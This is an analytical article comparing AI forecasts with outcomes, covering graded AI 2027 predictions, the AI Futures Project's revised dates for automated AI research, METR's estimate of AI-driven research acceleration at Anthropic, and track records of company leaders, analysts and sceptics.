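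That section is about China, and the group had seen no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects or made a huge effort to get chips. In March 2026, traders on Manifold's play-money market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* had already put the chance that China would nationalise AI research by the end of the year at only 9%. Two background details were more accurate. The best Chinese models were about seven months behind the American ones, close to the scenario's six, and the group still found 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power.

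AI 2027 was also wrong about security. It predicted that by mid-2026 OpenBrain would be able to keep out major criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees. The group judged that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't meet this standard because they were not secure against current AI agents, though they might do better on a test that covered only the theft of trained models.

The largest numerical error was on public attention to AI. The survey chosen to measure it showed no increase. The group suspects that it picked a poor measure, since AI seems much more prominent than it was a year earlier. That may be true, but forecasters fix criteria in advance to avoid replacing a measure after it gives a bad result.

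By August the group had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computation predictions for late 2025. A rough way to estimate the effect is to assume that the February average gave equal weight to five categories: SWE-bench at 0.19x, time horizon at 0.66x, revenue and valuation at 0.80x, uplift at 0.17x and computation at 1.1x. Their mean is 0.58x and their median is 0.66x, which match the two ends of the published range, so the assumption is probably close to right.

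| Change to the February categories | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.58x | 0.66x |
| Use 1.04x for the time horizon | 0.66x | 0.80x |
| Drop SWE-bench | 0.68x | 0.73x |
| Drop SWE-bench and computation | 0.54x | 0.66x |
| Drop SWE-bench and put valuation on schedule | 0.75x | 0.87x |

Dropping SWE-bench raises the mean by about 10 points without any change in the pace of AI. Valuation did catch up, as Lifland noted in the spring, which adds another 7 points. On these assumptions, more than half of the rise to 75% comes from leaving out an old prediction that missed. The effect would be smaller if the benchmark category included other tests with better results. Dropping computation as well would more than cancel the gain, but the group seems to have removed only the older computation predictions. If all 15 predictions count equally, dropping SWE-bench raises the mean only from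 75% to 79%.

The removal makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, because a benchmark score from mid-2025 is weak evidence of the pace in summer 2026. But a measure of how well the group forecast has to include the old misses, so the August figure of 70–90% is a poor measure of that and is not directly comparable with February's 65%.

### Outside graders

One independent tracker splits the scenario into 53 predictions. Its maintainer uses AI agents to collect evidence each week and approves every change of status by hand. In spring 2026 the totals were:

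| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The maintainer counts 27 of the 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track. The share rises to 61% without the predictions that nobody can test yet, and to 87% without the "emerging" ones as well. These percentages don't measure speed, as the group's 65% does, so the lower figure of 51% doesn't mean that the tracker is harsher. The tracker isn't fully independent of the group, since the maintainer checks some of the grades against the group's own.

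The tracker's maintainer thinks models probably passed 85% on SWE-bench about 10 to 12 months late. If the deadline was the end of June 2025, a change predicted to take three months took 13 to 15. That is 0.20–0.23 times the predicted pace, close to the 0.19 calculated from the scores.

The maintainer also sees a pattern of security risks arriving earlier than in the scenario and capabilities arriving later. *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, makes a similar point about Mythos, which found thousands of serious software flaws as a side effect of general training in coding and reasoning. FutureSearch had contributed more cautious forecasts to the original project, so its praise carries some weight. The update also cites Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract of July 2025, whereas in the scenario the Pentagon starts to contract with OpenBrain in late 2026.

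Some of the matches are loose, though. In the story, OpenBrain sidelines or fires individual employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this with the US government's attempt to blacklist Anthropic as a whole. Anyone looking for parallels will find some in any long, detailed story, and FutureSearch concedes that it can't measure how many details were right. It moved its own median forecast for the superhuman coder by only a year, from 2032 to 2031.

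Lifland and Kokotajlo had more at stake than these outside graders, and they chose the measures, settled the unclear cases and decided how to average. Not all of these choices favoured them. In February they used the lower average and kept their mistaken estimate of uplift as the starting point. They also published the alternative totals, so others can test the result.

The grades don't compare AI 2027 with other forecasters. One forum reader who doubted the scenario's events in 2027 found most of its predictions up to the end of 2026 unsurprising. The AI Digest survey, which opened about four months before AI 2027 came out, offers a partial baseline. Its respondents were also too optimistic about SWE-bench. Their median forecast for the combined revenue of three AI companies was about half the real figure, while the scenario's revenue forecast for the leading company was about 10% too low.

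## The AI Futures Project's dates for automated AI research

Some of AI 2027's predictions have been graded, but nobody can yet grade its most important claim, that AI will soon take over AI research. The AI Futures Project has published dates for this since April 2025. In 2025 it moved the dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier three times. It has explained most of these changes, so others can check how it handles new evidence.

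### Four milestones and their dates

The group has forecast four milestones, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest:

- **Automated Coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman coder:** AI can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
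- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the group means by AGI.

Astral Codex Ten reports Kokotajlo's median date, as of the launch of AI 2027, for an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves itself. The later dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026); Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026); and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). FutureSearch's slower forecasts are included for comparison.

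| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | – | – |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 | FutureSearch: 2032 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Halstead: January 2029 |
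| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | – | – |
| 2026 | Superhuman coder | – | – | FutureSearch: 2031 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | Halstead: 2027 |

Because the milestones changed, comparing the dates alone understates some revisions. Lifland's date moved about two years later during 2025, even though the new milestone was easier. In November 2026, he expected an SAR to arrive at least two years earlier than the date he had given in August for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone.

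The group also changed what the dates mean. Since August 2026 it has assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Earlier documents implied that the forecasters had allowed for slowdowns, although some forecasters hadn't.

### The 2025 model and titotal's critique

The group based its first forecasts partly on two models of when a superhuman coder would arrive. One extrapolated METR's time horizon at 80% success until it reached a chosen threshold. The other estimated when AI would reach the top of the research benchmark RE-Bench, then added time for the gap between benchmark tasks and real work. In June 2025, the blogger titotal published a long critique of the models and their code.

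The time-horizon model started at 15 minutes, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland set the threshold at ten years of work, while his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. They gave similar weight to two growth curves. On the exponential curve, the doubling time stays the same. On the "superexponential" one, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so n doublings take

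4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

This total never exceeds 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years wherever it starts. At 2,000 working hours a year, getting from 15 minutes to Lifland's threshold takes about 16 doublings, or 73 months on the exponential curve and 37 on the superexponential one. If AI started with 15-nanosecond tasks, the exponential curve would take 13 years longer, but the superexponential curve only eight months longer. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation from this absurd starting point, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

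titotal objected that the model had fixed values for both the starting horizon and the 10% reduction, with no allowance for uncertainty, even though the reduction had a large effect on the date. The forecasters' reasons for the superexponential curve were also thin. One was that going from week-long to year-long tasks might be half as hard as going from hour-long to week-long ones. titotal doubted this for language models, which learn from examples, because there are many more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

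Another reason was that companies had started releasing models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this supports slower growth, because if the early models were already several months old when they came out, progress took longer than the time between releases. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

When run backwards, the model also failed to match METR's earlier measurements or plausible estimates of how much AI had already sped up research. titotal showed that many other curves fitted METR's data well and gave very different dates.

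The group later published a detailed reply and paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding errors. The group traced much of the bad fit to a bug in the code that calculated how much AI speeds up research. With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve matched past horizons much better and the exponential curve matched them worse. The group admitted that this was luck, because it hadn't tested the model on past data before publishing it.

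Fixing that bug moved the median about nine months later. With Lifland's inputs, all the corrections from both critics and a few of the group's own moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The median wait from April 2025 almost doubled, from 28 months to 55. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

The group still defends the superexponential curve and thinks its original 45% weight was too low. METR measures a task by how long people take to do it, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches. This is a good argument that growth in the horizon must speed up eventually if such an AI is possible. But the forecast also depended on growth already speeding up in 2025 and on each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before,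 and the argument doesn't show either.

titotal thought people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little support. The group answered that people can't avoid assuming some date. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, is betting on how long legal careers will last. Lifland didn't rely entirely on the models himself. Their output with his inputs was December 2028, but his own median was 2030 because he expected them to contain mistakes he hadn't found.

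### The revisions of April and August 2026

The group replaced these models in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which still used time horizons to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5. They did so partly because METR (2026) had expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228, and the revised trend was faster. Claude Opus 4.6 and other new models had also kept up the fast growth seen since 2024.

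Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time. If growth is exponential, the lower requirement explains roughly a third of the shift in his date, which moved about a year and a half earlier.

Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August the group therefore added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on uplift in coding. It gave uplift the most weight and published a simple version with three inputs. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the model assumes that the amount above 1 grows exponentially:

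months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)).

Kokotajlo's values were a current uplift of 2x, a required uplift of 20x and a doubling time of five months. These give 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028. The other rows in this table change one input at a time.

| Input changed | Months | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None (Kokotajlo's values) | 21 | May 2028 |
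| Uplift now is 1.04x | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift now is 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 7 months | 30 | Early 2029 |
| Uplift needed is 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

Raising the required uplift from 20x to 32x delays the forecast date by less than four months. The current uplift affects the date much more and is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, which comes from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. The study probably underestimated uplift because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The 4x figure is the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff.

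The doubling time also depends on self-reports. Between two Anthropic surveys seven months apart, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x. The uplift above 1x therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second survey covered Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

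A survey by METR (2026) suggests slower growth. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. The gain from AI therefore rose from 0.3 to 1, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. They expected a multiplier of only 2.5 by March 2027, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months. But these figures measure value, and METR expects AI to increase the speed of work more than its value.

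The three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates in the full model, which made him slightly more confident. But they were not fully independent, because he had chosen the inputs for all of them. The group said that it had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

Lifland and Brendan Halstead, who was publishing his first forecast with the group, both allowed for the possibility that the model's dates might be too early. Halstead lowered the model's estimate of a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

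### METR's estimate and the move to 2027

Less than three months later, new evidence suggested that the model's forecasts had been too slow. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its AI models for free.

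METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

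When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may not extend to messier work.

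Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The AI Futures Project calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives 0.72, and adding that to 1 gives almost the same number, 1.72. Repeating this simple calculation with other figures shows how uncertain the estimate is.

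| METR's estimate of total acceleration | If AI caused 80% | If AI caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9x (main estimate) | 1.7x | 1.5x |
| 1.5x (low end of confidence interval) | 1.4x | 1.3x |
| 2.8x (high end of confidence interval) | 2.4x | 1.9x |
| 1.4x (with models from all developers) | 1.3x | 1.2x |

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November. The group calculated that such a speedup was five months ahead of AI 2027, although uplift had been one of the measures on which the scenario scored worst in the earlier grades. All the authors now thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

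Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the SAR. Extending the recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much research it had automated gave late 2027, while self-reported uplift gave mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from keeping only the runs of the existing model that matched METR's estimate. That date moved later when the group also required the runs to match a speedup of only 1.2x in May.

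These methods share much of their evidence. Several rely on Anthropic's data or its employees' impressions, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if the methods were independent.

### Has AI really made researchers ten times faster?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers much more. Part of the progress comes from using more computing power for training, so better algorithms would have to arrive perhaps 2–3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of 2–3, or 4–9 times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her rough estimate to 10x. This is close to the 12x that Anthropic staff reported in informal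 polls.

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but became more doubtful within weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that even a 7x speedup is implausible, because it would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. This assumes that a team has to be four times as large to work twice as fast, so that researchers who are seven times faster are worth 49 times as many ordinary researchers.

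OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier AI. By the same reasoning, that implies a speedup of only about 1.3x. But OpenAI's question compared its newest models with GPT-5.2, which is also useful for research, so the total speedup from AI must be higher.

Tadepalli (2026) thinks growth in computing power for experiments explains much of the gap. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as a major cause, but did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. Tadepalli concludes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI uplift caused less than half of the acceleration. This would put the AI-driven speedup below about 1.5x, which is still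 substantial but much less surprising given the group's August forecast.

The evidence for TED-AI is weaker still, because METR's estimate covers only how AI speeds up AI research. Many people with long timelines already expect that speedup, but they doubt that an AI excellent at AI research would quickly master other fields, because it would still need data from outside the company.

### Judging forecasts by their revisions

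A forecaster who expects to raise her probability next month should raise it now. Her future changes should therefore average out to zero, given what she knows today. There is also a limit on how much her probabilities should move. If p₀ is her first probability for an event and p₁, p₂ and so on are her later ones, then for a good forecaster

expected sum of squared changes = p₀(1 − p₀) − expected final value of p(1 − p).

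The right-hand side is the amount by which she expects her uncertainty to shrink. If she goes from 50% to 20% and back to 50%, her squared changes add up to 0.18, but she is as uncertain as when she began. Any good forecaster will sometimes do this, but one who does it often is overreacting to noise or using an unreliable model.

This test needs probabilities for a fixed event and deadline, such as an SAR by the end of 2027. Median dates are less suitable because they can move predictably. For instance, if an event has the same chance of happening every year, its median date moves one year later for each year that passes without it.

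The AI Futures Project has so far moved its medians both earlier and later. "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" it wrote in April. All three revisions in 2026 shortened the dates, which is only weak evidence that the group reacts too slowly, because three revisions in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time if each was equally likely to go either way.

The reasons for the revisions are more informative. The new time-horizon data in April was a good reason to change the forecast. The later corrections to the 2025 model were for problems the group could have caught before publication, by finding the bug and testing the model on past data. The group deserves credit for paying critics to find mistakes, but the size of the corrections shows that the original model was weak.

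The November revision is harder to judge. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who changed their forecast a lot after METR's report had probably made a mistake beforehand. Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x six weeks earlier, and company researchers had been predicting automated AI research for months. The AI Futures Project had mentioned such predictions in April but given them little weight. A large revision doesn't prove a mistake, though, since events with a 4% chance sometimes happen.

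The group may also have moved too far. To go from 4% to even odds on a speedup of at least 1.7x, someone would need a result like METR's to be 24 times as likely if the speedup is that large as if it is smaller (0.96 ÷ 0.04). The public evidence is probably not that strong, given how much METR's estimate depends on the method. But the 4% came from a model that Lifland and Halstead already distrusted, so their own probability should have been higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

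The failed November prediction is the most useful test of the model so far, because it gave a probability for something that could be observed within three months. The group couldn't settle on why the model had been wrong. If the group published similar predictions with every update, such as ranges for benchmark growth and surveyed uplift, it would build a track record well before the main milestones arrive. FutureSearch and sceptics like Tadepalli could forecast the same quantities, which would show whose short-term forecasts are more accurate.

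The milestones will be hard to grade. An Automated Coder exists when a company would rather lay off its engineers than give up AI, but no company is likely to face that choice, so deciding whether the milestone has been reached will take judgement. The forecasts for 2027 also apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI down much, so they will never resolve if the group gets the industry-wide pause it is calling for.

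## Company leaders, analysts and commentators compared

Leaders of AI companies have sometimes given earlier dates than the AI Futures Project, and critics often dismiss those dates as marketing. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that these leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, while almost everyone else expected too little progress. But on the AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades well-known predictions, only five had a final verdict in September 2026. One had come true, and company leaders had made three of the four that missed. Much of the difference comes from how Todd and the website's graders chose predictions, and whether they gave any credit for predictions that came true late.

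### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd assessed forecasts from AI 2027, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, and a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. He mostly compared each central forecast with what happened, without calculating Brier or log scores. He was partly grading himself, since he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025.

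| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average expert, superforecaster or member of the public | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
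| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | AI 2027: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Surveyed researchers: about 2054; Todd: 7% chance by December 2027 | Apparently September 2026 |

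The LiveCodeBench Pro result is higher than the 33% the Forecasting Research Institute reported for the benchmark's hard problems, but both are well above Todd's forecast. By his count, three of his panel forecasts were within the ranges he gave and two were much too low. He blames the misses on two mistakes. He had placed his forecasts about halfway between the long-run trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and progress followed the faster one. He had also thought of benchmark progress in percentage points, when steady progress may instead multiply a low score, making a rise from 2% to 4% as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

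Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. This doesn't hold for every question. On METR's time horizon, the superforecasters' median forecast was slightly higher than the experts', and the surveyed AI researchers' forecasts for mathematics were off by decades.

Todd also graded the forecasts in October, when many still had two months to run, so any of those that were too high couldn't yet be shown to be wrong. He thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. He also chose areas where progress was fast. He and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far.

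According to Todd, anyone who assumed that what company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well". That is a pace multiplier of between 0.33x and 1x, compared with 0.7–0.9x for AI 2027. Some other forecasts underestimated the pace of progress by more than a factor of three. In August 2025 Todd expected a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030. The best score reached 94% about 13 months later, whereas his forecast had allowed up to 64 months, so progress was roughly five times as fast as he expected.

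### The loudest predictions

The maintainers of the AI Forecast Ledger log what they call the "loudest" public predictions about AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11, of which six are still open. The other five are:

- **Hit:** AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a bet against the AI researcher Paul Christiano).
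- **Missed:** Deep learning outperforms radiologists within five years (Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technique, in 2016).
- **Missed:** AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk).
- **Missed:** AI agents join the workforce in 2025 (Sam Altman, head of OpenAI).
- **Missed:** AI writes 90% of code by 2025 (Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic).

One hit in five is very little evidence. Even if these predictions were a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%, and the list favors surprising predictions because those are the ones that become famous. It omits, for example, a 2025 prediction by Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, that models would be able to work alone for eight hours by mid-2026. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so he was right at a 50% success rate, though not at 80%.

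Deadlines also affect the comparison. AI Forecast Ledger's open predictions include Demis Hassabis's estimate of five to ten years until AGI and Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade away. Nobody can grade either for years. Predictions with the earliest dates are graded first, so at the start the graded predictions on a list like this will mostly be misses by optimists.

Some verdicts also depend on how the maintainers interpreted the prediction. Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists and that people should stop training radiologists. The maintainers graded this by whether AI had displaced radiologists, and marked it wrong because the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows his advice was bad, but AI could outperform radiologists at reading scans without replacing them. Altman's miss is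 also debatable, since coding agents spread quickly among programmers in 2025. Even the hit is hard to interpret, because Yudkowsky may not have expected the event he bet on. He only had to think it more likely than Christiano did.

Other lists give different impressions because they cover different forecasters and predictions. The AI Prophecy Index tracks Aschenbrenner, Cotra and the researcher Carl Shulman, who publish long arguments with many checkable details. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* includes only failed predictions. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades 12 predictions about 2025 and finds one correct and one partly correct. Most of the others expected too much from AI, but Taylor warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI.

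### Ninety percent of the code

At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei described a world in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months", which means by September 2025 at the latest. According to the transcript, CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he added that in twelve months AI "may be" writing essentially all of the code, while programmers would still decide what to build and how to design it. The twelve-month prediction is too hedged to grade as right or wrong.

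He didn't specify whose code he meant, or whether short scripts that someone runs once and throws away should count.

| What counts as "the code" | Around the deadline | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase | About 50% | More than 80% in May 2026 |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | 90% or more, by its leaders' estimates |
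| Code written by professional developers everywhere | 42% in 2025, including code that AI only helped with | 47% in mid-2026 |

The 2025 figures for Anthropic are estimates, based partly on private conversations with staff, from *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published about seven months after the prediction. The later figures are from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The industry figures come from two surveys. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) gives the 42%, an average from a survey of 1,149 people. Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026) reports the 47% from a survey by the software company JetBrains.

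Graded yes or no, Amodei's prediction about the share of code written by AI is wrong unless scripts count. Most listeners probably took him to mean code that people keep, or code across the whole software industry, so the ledger's verdict is reasonable. Taylor also marks the prediction false, partly because she doesn't think the number of lines is a relevant measure. That objection seems too harsh, since Amodei predicted the share of code, even if it's a poor guide to productivity. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of their code, because AI also writes a lot of code of little value.

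Amodei's forecast does better for merged code at Anthropic when judged by how late it was. AI's share was still above 80% after 14 months. That probably understates Claude's contribution, because the remaining lines include some that neither Claude nor a person wrote. If Claude wrote 81% of the lines and other software generated 10%, Claude wrote 90% of the lines not generated by other software. Assuming that Amodei's target was reached at about that point, and taking 4.5 months as the middle of his range, the pace was about 0.3x. This is near the bottom of Todd's range for company leaders.

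Other large companies had similar figures. Google's share rose from 50% in autumn 2025 to 75% in April 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's president gave a figure close to Anthropic's 80% that month.

For the industry as a whole, the prediction still hasn't come true after almost 21 months. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents started over 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to code) on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. If the odds keep rising at that rate, agents will start 90% of them by about autumn 2027, more than two and a half years after Amodei spoke. The comparison is rough because people may rewrite what an agent starts.

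Redwood Research also scored the prediction as a probability. If 4.5 months was Amodei's median, he might have given it about a 65% chance of coming true within six months and a 35% chance of failing, as it did. Someone who had given it a 10% chance of coming true would have outscored him by log₂(0.90 ÷ 0.35) = 1.4 bits. A one-bit lead means having given the actual outcome twice as much probability. Redwood Research estimated the difference at a little over one bit. That counts against Amodei, but isn't enough on its own to show that he is a bad forecaster.

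### A hit rate without probabilities

Graders can avoid choosing only famous claims by following one forecaster who makes a similar number of predictions every year. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

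Counting partial hits changes the hit rate a lot in some years. The forecasters graded their own 2025 predictions as two hits, five partials and three misses, which gives a hit rate of 20% if only full hits count and 70% if every partial counts as a hit. They advise readers to treat the partials with suspicion, and they publish a reason for each verdict so that others can disagree.

Even with perfect grading, 48% could be a good or a bad result, depending on how likely the predicted events were. The authors argue that most of their predictions were about unlikely events, but they gave no probabilities.

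| Probability on every prediction | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.43 |

Authors with a hit rate of about 50% would be well calibrated if they had given each prediction an even chance, but badly overconfident if they had been 90% sure. If informed readers would have said 20%, an author who said 50% would have beaten them comfortably.

The predictions also varied in difficulty. The State of AI Report's list of correct predictions included one that Nvidia's challengers would fail to significantly weaken its position, and another that an open model would beat OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests. The first was a forecast of no change, while the second required another developer to catch up with a leading company within a year.

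The forecasters find that their misses were mostly about timing. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. Spending passed that figure later, but they count the prediction as a miss, arguing that a forecast should be able to fail by missing its deadline. This is fair for a reader who needed to know what would happen that year, but a reader judging whether the forecasters understand the technology should also consider that they were early and not simply wrong.

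With half credit for partly correct predictions, those about what AI companies would do scored highest (75%), and those about geopolitics and investment scored lowest (38% each). Geopolitics and investment had only four predictions each, so one more correct prediction would have raised either score by up to 25 points.

### Grading the sceptics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, predicted in 2025 that by the end of the year no single system would solve more than four of the tasks from his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Taylor marks this correct and thinks AI could perhaps do one of the tasks, a test of reading comprehension.

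Yes-or-no grading with short deadlines tends to favour sceptics, because most dramatic events don't happen in any given year. Marcus's prediction would have been correct whether AI was two years or fifty years away from doing the tasks.

Marcus did worse on mathematics. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year. Todd reports that Marcus called this forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. A strict grader might mark Schmidt wrong for being a few months late, but he was much closer than Marcus. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, an earlier sceptic, predicted that by 2020 the press would be reporting the end of the deep-learning era. GPT-3, a deep-learning model, came out that year.

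Lateness is hard to measure for a prediction that something won't happen, unless the sceptic also says when it will. In 2024, for example, the AI developer Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. Taylor marks this false, and its Brier score is a fairly poor 0.36. The researchers surveyed that December gave a median date of about 2054, which would have looked right at the end of 2025. But AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems, in November 2026, less than a year after McLau's deadline and about 28 years before the researchers' median date.

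Bets can help because the odds imply an upper or lower limit on the probability each side assigns. Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, bet the mathematician Daniel Litt at 3 to 1 that within five years AI will be able to write number theory papers good enough for a leading journal. If Besiroglu wins three dollars for each dollar he risks, the bet makes sense for him when he thinks the chance is above 25%, and for Litt when he thinks it is below 25%.

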